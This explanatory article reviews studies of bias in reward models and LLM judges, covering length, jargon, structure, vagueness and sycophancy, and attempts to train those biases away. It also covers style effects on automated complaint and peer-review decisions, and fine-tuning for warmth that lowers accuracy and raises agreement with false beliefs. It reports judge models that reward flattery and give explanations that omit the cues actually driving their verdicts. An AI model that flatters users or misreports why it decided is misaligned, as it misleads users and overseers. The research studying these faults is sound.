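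The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. For length, structure and jargon, they took short questions from Chatbot Arena. A sycophantic answer needs an opinion to agree with, so they generated questions that contained one, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language technology research, which call for specific answers.

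Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Most were crowd workers who had passed a test for AI tasks and had to justify their choices. The vagueness questions required expertise, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs. Four open reward models scored the same answers, and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the better answer in each pair.

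Some of the rewrites changed more than wording. To make an answer vague, the researchers asked GPT-4o for a broad overview without enough detail, which removes substance. In their published example, the vague answer is also a series of labeled points while the specific one is ordinary prose, so a model biased toward structured text might choose the vague answer because of its layout.

### Skew and miscalibration

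Bharadwaj and colleagues use two measures. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the answer with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

In this invented example, a reward model scores plain and jargon-filled answers to five questions:

| Pair | Score, plain | Score, jargon | Model prefers | People prefer | Same choice? |
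|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | Jargon | Jargon | Yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | Jargon | Plain | No |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Jargon | Plain | No |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | Plain | Jargon | No |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Plain | Plain | Yes |

The model prefers jargon in three of the five pairs, a skew rate of 60%. People prefer it in two, so their skew rate is 40%. The model and people disagree on three pairs, so the miscalibration rate is 60%. The skew rates are only 20 points apart because people prefer jargon in pair 4 and the model doesn't, which cancels one of the two pairs where the reverse is true. If the model had preferred the plain answer in pair 3, its skew rate would have matched people's, but it would still have disagreed with them on two of the five pairs.

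Neither measure accounts for how strong a preference is. The lead of 0.1 in pair 3 counts as much as the lead of 0.6 in pair 1, although a chatbot in training would gain more from the larger one. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralizes features like formatting, verbosity and tone in the preferred answer, leaves the rejected answer unchanged, and records both how far the gap between their scores moves and whether the order flips. But it gives a pair a sensitivity of zero if no valid rewrite is available, which could make a reward model look more robust than it is.

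### Where models and people disagreed

The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. They disagreed in more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness, which is worse than guessing.

The reward models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time and people chose it only 20.9% of the time, so people disliked jargon while the models were close to neutral. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. GPT-4o had padded these longer answers, so people's dislike of them fits Hu and colleagues' finding that length helps mainly when it adds information.

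The reward models' strongest preference was for structure. They chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, and the miscalibration rate was only about 15%. Measured against human choices, this preference is hardly a bias. But this comparison, like AlpacaEval's with Arena, can't detect a bias that models and people share.

The judge models chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. A developer who replaces a reward model with a judge model could therefore end up rewarding flattery much more. The flattery in the test was mild, since the researchers had told GPT-4o not to be "over the top".

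The human majority is an unreliable standard for some of these features. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement on a scale where a unanimous vote counts as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. On that scale, 74.1% for sycophancy means that all three raters agreed on only 19 of the 85 pairs with a majority, and 71.9% for length means they agreed on 14 of 89. Three people flipping coins would agree a quarter of the time, or on about 21 pairs for sycophancy and 22 for length. Even a perfect judge would often disagree with such a majority, so the miscalibration rates for these two features are hard to interpret. The judge models' high skew rate for sycophancy is more informative, because it shows a clear preference where people as a group had none.

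Raters agreed most about vagueness, voting unanimously on 56 of 98 pairs. But the raters were the paper's authors, who knew what they were testing for.

### Tracing the preferences to training data

All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was labeled the better one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was labeled better 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn these preferences and apply them where they don't belong.

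The researchers then correlated the difference in each feature between two answers with which answer won. In the rewritten pairs, the correlation averaged −0.12 for people's choices and +0.36 for the reward models'. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, but the signs matter more than the sizes, because on average people slightly preferred answers with less of a feature, while the models tended to score answers with more of it higher.

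This doesn't establish that the training data caused the preferences. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation between the feature and the preferred response was about the same in the training data as in people's judgments of the rewritten pairs. If the reward models had simply copied the training labels, they should have penalized padding as people did. Some of their preferences may have come from elsewhere, such as the language models they were built on.

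Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, tested the effect of training data directly. They removed all pairs containing lists or bold text from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. Then they added small numbers of pairs in which the winning answer had the formatting and the losing answer was the same text without it, and trained again. This table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the resulting reward model preferred the formatted answer:

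| Share of added pairs | Lists | Bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 57.5 |
| 0.14% | 71.5 | 61.0 |
| 0.35% | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| 0.70% | 77.5 | 88.0 |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs, which was enough to produce a clear preference for lists where there had been no preference either way.

The added pairs probably had such a strong effect because their answers differed only in formatting, so nothing else could explain the label. The researchers had also removed any pairs that might have trained the opposite preference. The same share of biased votes would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset, where answers differ in dozens of ways.

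Zhang and colleagues then used the reward models to train chatbots, which began to use more lists and bold text. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained neither. The effect was stronger in online training, where the chatbot keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. A chatbot trained online used as much of this formatting after 20,000 questions as one trained offline did after 60,000.

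### Training the preference away

The simplest fix is to delete the biased data, but formatting is so common that this removes too much of it. When Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing lists or bold text, they lost 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on difficult chat comparisons fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Their alternative gives the reward model two outputs during training, one for quality and one for formatting. Training penalizes any correlation between the quality output and the amount of formatting, and afterwards only the quality output is used. In the version that worked best on lists, the preference for lists fell from 92.5% to 54.0% with no loss of accuracy. The method needs a feature that a program can count, so it can't be used for flattery or vagueness.

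Bharadwaj and colleagues instead used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds rewritten examples to the training data. They took pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model on 500 to 1,000 of these altered pairs per feature, leaving the preferred answers unchanged. *RewardExplainer* uses the same method for biases that it discovers automatically.

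Suppose the plain advice in the houseplant example had beaten an answer that recommends watering every day. GPT-4o would add "I care deeply about getting this right" to the bad advice, and the reward model would learn to keep ranking it below the plain answer. But none of the new pairs has good advice with caring phrases beating bad advice without them, so the reward model can fit the pairs either by ignoring caring phrases or by penalizing them. It could also learn to penalize GPT-4o's polish, since GPT-4o rewrites only the losing answer.

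After this training, the average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew rates and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. These are the changes for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Feature | Change in skew rate | Change in miscalibration rate |
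|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Almost all of the improvement comes from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, though both changes could be due to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute them to overcorrection, because the reward models had rewarded structure as much as people did and sycophancy somewhat less. Overcorrection is to be expected when the feature loses in every example.

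The researchers also trained the reward models on length, jargon and vagueness together, but not on structure or sycophancy. The skew rate for jargon fell to just over 23%, close to people's 20.9%, and the rate for length fell to 45.2%, still well above people's 33.7%. They didn't retrain the judge models, which are proprietary and had the strongest preference for flattery in the study.

A test in which every rejected answer is long and polished can't detect overcorrection either. *BiasReducer* includes 1,000 real Arena pairs in which people rejected an answer that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting. These pairs need no rewriting, so off-target changes aren't a problem. But a reward model that always picked the shorter answer would get a perfect score on them.

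Lamparth and colleagues showed that correcting one bias can create another, and they also found a link between length and sycophancy. They analyzed 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict. Answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. A reward model trained to give short answers higher scores could therefore also give higher scores to endorsements. The chatbot's sycophancy didn't change significantly in their experiment with a length penalty, but the link is a reason to check for this effect.

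### Rewarding quality as well

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method developed at Google DeepMind. Crome also trains reward models on rewritten answers, but its rewrites change the substance. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance, then makes a good answer worse, or a poor answer better, in one of them. For the houseplant question, it might delete the advice to wait a few days, and the reward model would learn to prefer the complete answer.

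Crome also teaches the reward model what to ignore. It pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. As answers to "How do I renew a passport?", the caring and plain houseplant answers are equally useless, so any difference in their scores must come from something other than usefulness. The training penalty for a tie is

−½ × [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the logistic function. The penalty is smallest when Δ is zero. Unlike Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, these pairs give the reward model no reason to dislike caring phrases, and nobody has to list the unwanted features in advance. They do rely on the reward model applying what it learned from useless answers to useful ones.

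The pairwise version of Crome, built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier method designed to resist superficial features. The largest gains were in safety and reasoning. Crome also beat both methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration that preserve an answer's meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant additions. These alterations still cut its accuracy by 19.8%, only slightly less than the 21.5% for the earlier method. This means much of its advantage comes from being more accurate in general.

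Leaving out the tied pairs made the results worse, which suggests that examples of good and bad substance alone aren't enough. Srivastava and colleagues also tried creating ties by paraphrasing answers, but warn that this can accidentally change their quality. Pairing existing answers with an unrelated question requires no further rewriting.

### Biases in newer reward models

The reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study date from 2024. *One Bias After Another*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested five others, four of them near the top of a current benchmark. It found that reward models still favor answers that agree with the user, in addition to penalizing padding and expressed doubt.

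The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message, using only questions where the reward model gave the correct answer the highest score without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the four newer models favored it 24% to 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the older one. Favoring a false answer is a failure of substance, and a reward model could have this problem even if flattering phrases didn't affect its scores.

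The paper also offers a repair that needs no retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, h, before it calculates a score. To find the part of h that represents expressed doubt, the researchers averaged the lists for answers that began with "I'm not entirely sure", subtracted the average for the same answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they removed it from every answer:

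h_new = h − (p · h) × p

Here p · h measures how far the answer's list of numbers points in the direction of doubt. On average, accuracy now fell by almost nothing when a correct answer expressed doubt. On math questions, the share of cases in which one model ranked a wrong answer that expressed doubt above a confident wrong one rose from 0.7% to 60.2%. Accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed.

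The repair had a downside, though. Before it, when the newer models could identify the right answer to a math question, they almost always preferred that answer stated plainly rather than with doubt. Afterwards they did so only 60% to 74% of the time.

The same method reduced length bias but failed to fix the bias toward agreeing with users. Removing the agreement direction made the reward models agree less with users who were wrong, but it also either made them agree less with users who were right or caused other problems. Agreement is often correct, so a reward model can't discount all of it as it can with padding.

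### Judges that don't mention the cue

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether developers could find such biases by reading judge models' explanations of their choices. It attached labels to answers instead of rewriting them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of explanatory answers from Reddit and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers labeled one text in each pair as, for example, recent and the other as old, then swapped the labels. The texts stayed the same, so only the labels could systematically change the verdicts.

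GPT-4o chose the first explanation 72% of the time when it was labeled as from 2025 and the second as from 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. It chose the first explanation 62% of the time when it was labeled as from a human expert and the second as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time after the swap. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labeled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model, and 61% of the time after the swap. Many of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 percentage points, which is small for 100 pairs.

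Neither model mentioned a label in any of its explanations. They justified their choices with qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

Preferring a newer factual explanation can be sensible, because one from 1950 may be out of date. That makes GPT-4o's preference easier to defend, but it doesn't excuse the failure to mention the date. The prompt may have contributed to this omission, since it told the judges to consider correctness and clarity and asked for only a brief explanation. Still, a judge model that prefers an answer for its caring opening might cite its clarity instead, so developers need to change the wording and see whether the verdict changes.

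## Changing the style of complaints and papers while keeping the facts

Style can also sway models that make decisions about people. Two studies from late 2026 had a language model rewrite whole documents in different styles while keeping the facts, then checked whether other models still reached the same decisions. One used complaints about banks and the other used scientific papers.

### Bank complaints in 36 styles

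In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of age, education, social status and urban, suburban or rural home. The instructions allowed changes to vocabulary, sentence structure and tone, but not to facts, allegations or requests. The main test used 1,000 complaints, which produced 72,000 rewrites. Priest fixed the main hypotheses before generating any of the rewrites.

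Three models then decided whether the bank should do nothing, take a step such as correcting its records, or pay the customer. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged their own rewrites. Jev, a commercial decision model that gives a probability for each outcome, judged both sets.

Complaints written in the style of older, college-educated or higher-status people got slightly better outcomes. The largest gap in payments was for education. GPT-4o-mini awarded money to college-style complaints 0.47 percentage points more often than to high-school-style ones (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.83). Overall, it awarded money in 8.6% of cases.

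Individual decisions changed more than these averages suggest, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in an average:

| Decision model | Chance that two styles of a complaint get different payment decisions | Complaints without a unanimous payment decision across all 36 styles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

Little of this instability comes from the type of person the rewrite imitates. Priest broke down the variation in Jev's payment probability among versions of the same complaint. The imitated person accounted for 1.6%, counting only effects that appeared in both models' rewrites. The choice of rewriting model accounted for 47%. Another 39% came mostly from the wording of individual rewrites, and 12% came from random noise and the order of the options. An experiment with a single rewriting model would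 have missed the largest source.

The decision models did respond to facts. Priest added a documented bank error to one version of 200 complaints and made the problem the customer's fault in another. GPT-4o-mini's payment rates for the two versions differed by 91.5 percentage points.

### Checking the rewritten complaints

To check that the style had changed, Priest had Jev rate every rewrite on 19 attributes. Among versions of the same complaint, the choice of person to imitate explained 73% of the variation in vocabulary and 71% of the variation in formality, but at most 2.3% of the variation in any content attribute, such as the evidence cited or the severity of the harm. These ratings are too coarse to catch a single wrong date, and Jev was also one of the decision models.

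Priest therefore had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare a sample of 40 complaints with all 36 of GPT-4o-mini's rewrites of each, without seeing the decisions. Priest told them to check details including amounts, dates, responsibility, negation and certainty, and to judge whether each difference could change the outcome. Claude found a difference that could do so in 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. The two models rarely flagged the same rewrites (kappa = 0.16), so the true rate is uncertain. They didn't check GPT-5-mini's rewrites, so some of the 47% could reflect facts that one rewriting model changed and the other kept.

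Both auditors caught at least 98% of the changes that Priest had planted to test them, but those changes were large and sat in otherwise unchanged text. *Same Change, Different Meaning* found that judge models catch altered claims more easily in such text. The itemized instructions probably helped too, but nobody measured how well the auditors spot small changes in a full rewrite.

With the flagged rewrites removed, GPT-4o-mini's payment decisions differed for 4.7% of the remaining pairs, compared with 5.0% of all pairs from the same complaints. The factual changes that the auditors noticed therefore explain little of the instability.

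### Rewriting every complaint in one standard style

If style affects decisions, one remedy is to give every text the same style first. Priest had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 36 versions of 500 complaints in plain, neutral, polite English with events in chronological order. Priest then recalculated how much of the variation was explained by which person was imitated, to see whether the differences in style had disappeared.

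An invented example with two complaints shows how this measure works. The numbers are formality ratings from 0 to 1:

| | High school, before | College, before | High school, after | College, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Complaint B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Before standardization, the two versions of complaint A lie 0.3 above and below their average, and those of complaint B lie 0.1 above and below theirs. On average, the college style adds 0.2 and the high school style subtracts 0.2. The share of variation that education explains is

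(4 × 0.2²) / (2 × 0.3² + 2 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 80%

After standardization, the same calculation gives 0.0001 / 0.001, or 10%. Education now explains little of the variation, but average formality has risen from 0.5 to 0.9. The measure doesn't reflect that rise because it compares the versions only with one another.

In the study, the share similarly fell from 0.70 to 0.12 for formality and from 0.55 to 0.04 for grammar. It fell only from 0.72 to 0.32 for vocabulary, so some of the differences remained. The standard style was formal and unemotional, so the average formality rating rose by 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale and the emotion rating fell by 0.14.

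Standardization almost eliminated GPT-4o-mini's education and status gaps. On a scale where 0 is no action and 2 is a payment, the education gap fell from 0.031 to 0.002 and the status gap from 0.024 to 0.003. A repeat on 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm this. Jev's gaps reversed. Its advantage for older-sounding complaints went from 0.015 to −0.012, and its advantage for college-style complaints from 0.008 to −0.007. Standardization didn't make Jev's individual decisions more stable and made GPT-4o-mini's at most slightly more stable, probably because a standardized text is just another paraphrase.

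Standardizing text has had mixed results elsewhere too. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied judge models' tendency to favor their own answers. Rewriting the answers in an "attractive" style reduced this bias from 18.7% to 7.2% for a small Llama model, so the new style didn't have to be neutral to help. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), judge models had badly misgraded 72 student math solutions. After the researchers standardized the writing, 88.9% of the grades were still badly wrong, so style was evidently not the main problem.

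### Confident and hesitant versions of papers

*Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-based Peer Review* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used 504 papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each paper in four ways. The confident version had more boosters, such as "clearly", and fewer hedges, such as "may", while the hesitant version had the reverse. The other two imitated native and non-native writers of English without adding grammatical errors. Six models reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

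All six preferred the confident versions. The table gives percentages of papers, counting a score of 5 or more as acceptance:

| Reviewer | Confident scored higher | Hesitant scored higher | Only confident accepted | Only hesitant accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
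| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55 | 19 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

The p-value was 0.01 for Gemini and below 0.001 for the others. For Claude, the confident versions led by 34 percentage points, and the published percentages imply a margin of error of about 5 points.

The number of changed decisions depends heavily on how close a reviewer's scores are to the cutoff. Claude's averages were close to it, at 4.6 for confident and 4.2 for hesitant versions, so a small shift changed many decisions. Gemma and Qwen accepted nearly everything. Some changes are also noise, especially for Gemini, whose scores for the same paper typically varied by more than a point. Gemini accepted only the native version of 11.1% of papers and only the non-native version of 10.9%, although neither it nor any of the other five reviewers significantly preferred native or non-native writing. The difference between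 the last two columns is therefore more informative than either column alone.

### Whether the papers' claims survived

Word counts confirm that the style changed. Hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, confident ones 0.8 and the originals 1.5. The hesitant versions were much further from ordinary scientific writing than the confident ones, so the results mainly show the effect of heavy hedging.

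The evidence that the content survived is weaker. Vasu and colleagues compared embeddings of the original and rewritten passages and found similarities of at least 0.997, where 1 is identical. But embeddings can miss changes in certainty. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings. A judge model rated 37.5% to 64% of each model's paraphrases as more or less certain than the original, yet the embeddings remained very similar.

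Vasu and colleagues also used AlignScore, a model that rates factual consistency. The confident versions scored 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895, though the hesitant score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed hedges and boosters before comparing the texts. They report no human check of the rewrites. Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) included a human check in *Judging a Review by its Cover*, a study of rewritten peer reviews. Three graduate students examined 50 pairs, and in 94% of their judgments the rewrite gave a paper's authors essentially the same feedback as the original. Even so, the rewritten reviews scored significantly differently from the originals on 23 of the 29 quality measures tested.

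In the examples that Vasu and colleagues took from their own paper, the rewrites change the claims. The confident version changes the statement that a rewrite "should preserve the scientific content" to say that it "preserves" it, which turns a requirement into a result. The hesitant version says that the largest effect "appears to occur" for Claude, although the counts clearly show that it does. A reviewer could reasonably trust a paper less if its authors seem unsure of their own counts. The checks therefore don't fully support the claim that reviewers reward confident rhetoric "independent of scientific content".

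A follow-up changed individual words using fixed rules. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores that all three reviewers gave, with Claude scoring 39% of papers lower and 6% higher. But adding boosters to the hesitant versions also lowered scores, which should have risen if the reviewers rewarded confidence. Clumsy insertions may explain part of both drops. For Claude, at least, hedges lowered scores much more than boosters did. With boosters, it scored 23% of papers lower and 12% higher.

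### A stripped text still has a style

The same reviewers also scored the original papers:

| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |

Gemini scored the confident rewrite of a paper 0.55 points lower than the original, more than twice the difference between the two rewrites. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 5 had instructions to remove all references to appendices, so both rewrites may lack the original's pointers to proofs or extra experiments. Vasu and colleagues also point out that the originals aren't neutral in style, because their authors hedge to different degrees.

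Rewriting can also raise scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model each paper and an AI review of it, then asked it to rewrite the paper. The rewrites raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points. The effect of a rewrite depends on the rewriter, its instructions and the style it produces.

The same applies to deleting a trait phrase. Without its caring opening, the houseplant answer begins with "Check the soil before you water again", which some readers will find brisk. Readers who prefer the caring answer may be rewarding care or penalizing briskness. A third version could open with "Thanks for your question. Here is what I would check on your plant." This opening is polite but not especially caring, and it is thirteen words long, like the caring one. If readers prefer this version to the brisk one as often as they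 prefer the caring version to it, the caring words had no special appeal. Researchers who test only one stripped version should describe their result as a preference between two styles. It also helps to have more than one model do the stripping, as with Priest's two rewriting models.

### Hedges that carry information

Some phrases that look like style are part of the substance. The plain houseplant answer says that yellow lower leaves "usually" mean too much water. A program that deleted hedges would remove that word and make the advice false. *Same Change, Different Meaning* suggests checking whether the rewrite rules out a situation that the original allows. Deleting "usually" rules out leaves that are yellow from a lack of nutrients, while deleting "let me be careful" rules out nothing about the plant.

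Priest's measures treat hedging as both style and substance. The attribute ratings count a hesitant tone as part of the delivery, which shouldn't affect the decision, but the auditors' instructions count the difference between "the bank made an error" and "I think the bank may have made an error" as factual. Emotion is ambiguous too, since distress can show that a customer is vulnerable and that the bank should treat them with more care. Priest therefore recommends keeping the original complaint for the record and for human review.

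Telling a model to preserve certainty isn't enough to protect such phrases. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty, the share of paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%.

A statement of doubt about the answer itself is useful if it tends to appear when the answer is wrong. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns of a collaborative task that were incorrect. People then accepted 34% of the incorrect turns instead of 59%, with no significant change for correct ones. Treating such hedges as style and removing them would make the errors more convincing.

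Researchers can test whether a model's hedges reflect its own uncertainty by asking it the same question many times. If the answers contradict one another, the model is uncertain and should hedge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a score for how closely hedging follows this uncertainty, where 1 is a perfect match. Leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, so their hedges carry some information but are often misplaced. Removing the hedges matters little to a judge model that can verify the answer, but a reader who can't verify it loses a useful warning.

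## Warm wording, accuracy and agreement

Rewriting a finished answer doesn't change the model that wrote it, but a developer who wants a warmer chatbot usually trains it to write differently, and that training could also change what it says. One experiment tested this by training models on warmer wording and checking their answers for errors. Another varied warmth and agreement separately to see which influenced readers.

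### Training models on warmer replies

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, started with 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 conversations that users had shared online. They had GPT-4o rewrite every reply to sound as if it came from the user's closest friend. They instructed it to preserve all facts and technical details and add little length, but also to express empathy, offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings.

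The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, training the finished models further on a small set of examples. This was like giving them thousands of houseplant answers reworded to sound caring, with the advice unchanged. If wording and advice were separate in the models, fine-tuning would change their tone but not their advice.

To check that the models had become warmer, Ibrahim and colleagues used a score called SocioT Warmth, which comes from *HumT DumT* (2025). GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, estimates how likely a text is after a warm opening, such as "My friend said" or "My mentor said", and after a distant one, such as "The stranger said" or "The examiner said". The score is the logarithm of the ratio:

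SocioT Warmth = log [P(text | warm context) / P(text | distant context)]

If "I care deeply about getting this right" were three times as likely under GPT-2 after a warm opening as after the contrasting one, its score would be log 3, or about 1.1. A text scores 0 if it is equally likely after both openings, and below 0 if it sounds more like a stranger or an examiner. The five models' scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so the researchers tested the models after two passes.

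The SocioT Warmth score is only a rough guide. The four people who checked it for *HumT DumT* agreed only moderately about which texts were warm, although the texts they called warm scored higher on average. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), the score matched human judgments of which of two answers was more empathetic only 31% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Part of the mismatch may arise because a text can sound like a friend without showing much empathy. The score may also count agreement as warmth, since friends probably contradict people less often than examiners do.

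*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the version published in Nature, also reports that people who rated the replies found the trained models warmer. The claim that the models became warmer therefore doesn't depend on this score alone.

### More errors, especially with false beliefs or sadness

Ibrahim and colleagues tested each model on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), conspiracy theories (Disinfo) and medical exam questions reworded as conversation (MedQA). GPT-4o graded the replies against reference answers, and its grades matched those of two human graders on 90% and 86% of a sample. Judge models' bias toward flattering replies is unlikely to explain a higher error rate in warm models, since it would raise the scores of warm replies.

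Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.2 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a logistic regression that controls for the model and the test. Because the original error rates were 4% to 35%, the relative increase averaged about 60%.

In one example, the researchers asked the warm GPT-4o which war without American participation had the most casualties. It thanked the user for feeling comfortable enough to share, named World War II, and added that the United States had played a significant role in it.

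The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users sounded sad and shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

When users stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. In the same analysis, the warm models also made more errors when users stated no belief, with a gap of 7.6 points, so the false belief accounts for only about 3.4 of the 11 points. The 11-point gap therefore overstates how much more the warm models deferred to users.

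The results varied widely between models. This table gives the increase in error rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four tests:

| Model | Plain question | False belief | Sad user | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 13.4 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 13.2 | 20.8 | 27.5 |
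| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The abstracts of both versions of the paper report that error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, though the average increase was 7.43. On plain questions, only Mistral's increase was in that range. Across the 90 combinations of model, personal remark and stated belief in the preprint, the increase reached 10 points in about a third, mostly for Mistral and Qwen, so the abstracts describe the worse cases rather than the typical one.

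The university's press release, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), reported the range as "up to 30% less accurate", which confuses percentage points with percentages. In the worst case in the table, Qwen's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 49.3%, a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or 36%.

The average effect of sadness also did not hold for every model. Sadness widened the gap for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral and GPT-4o.

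### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the models' general abilities and safety. On standard tests of broad knowledge and grade-school math, four of the five models stayed within three points of their original scores. The exception, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. All five refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most of the warm models therefore seem to have kept their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation.

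The warm models' replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. Controlling for length reduces the effect of warmth training from 7.43 points to 6.99. Length is a mediator because the training shortened the replies.

Refusals may have distorted some of the comparison. The researchers left them out of the error rates, except on Disinfo, where a refusal counted as correct. The original Llama 70B refused 4.5% of the MedQA prompts, while the warm version refused only 0.4%. If the original model tended to refuse questions it would have got wrong, leaving them out made it look more accurate. The same could be true of Llama 8B, but the other three models rarely refused MedQA questions before or after training.

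In the most informative control, the researchers trained Llama 70B and Qwen 32B on the replies after GPT-4o had rewritten them in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). On plain questions, Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.2 points after cold training and by 9.7 after warm training. Llama's rose by 7.1 points after cold training and fell by 4.8 after warm training. The Nature version adds results for GPT-4o, whose accuracy hardly changed with cold training. Training on these conversations therefore didn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

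Llama's improvement suggests that a colder style can change accuracy too. The researchers cut off replies after 300 tokens, so Llama may have improved because it got to the point sooner and was more likely to give its answer before the cutoff.

Ibrahim and colleagues also prompted the original models to be warm instead of training them to be. Qwen became 4.1 points less accurate on plain questions and 9.3 points less accurate when users stated a false belief. Llama 70B became 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, and its accuracy hardly changed when users stated a false belief.

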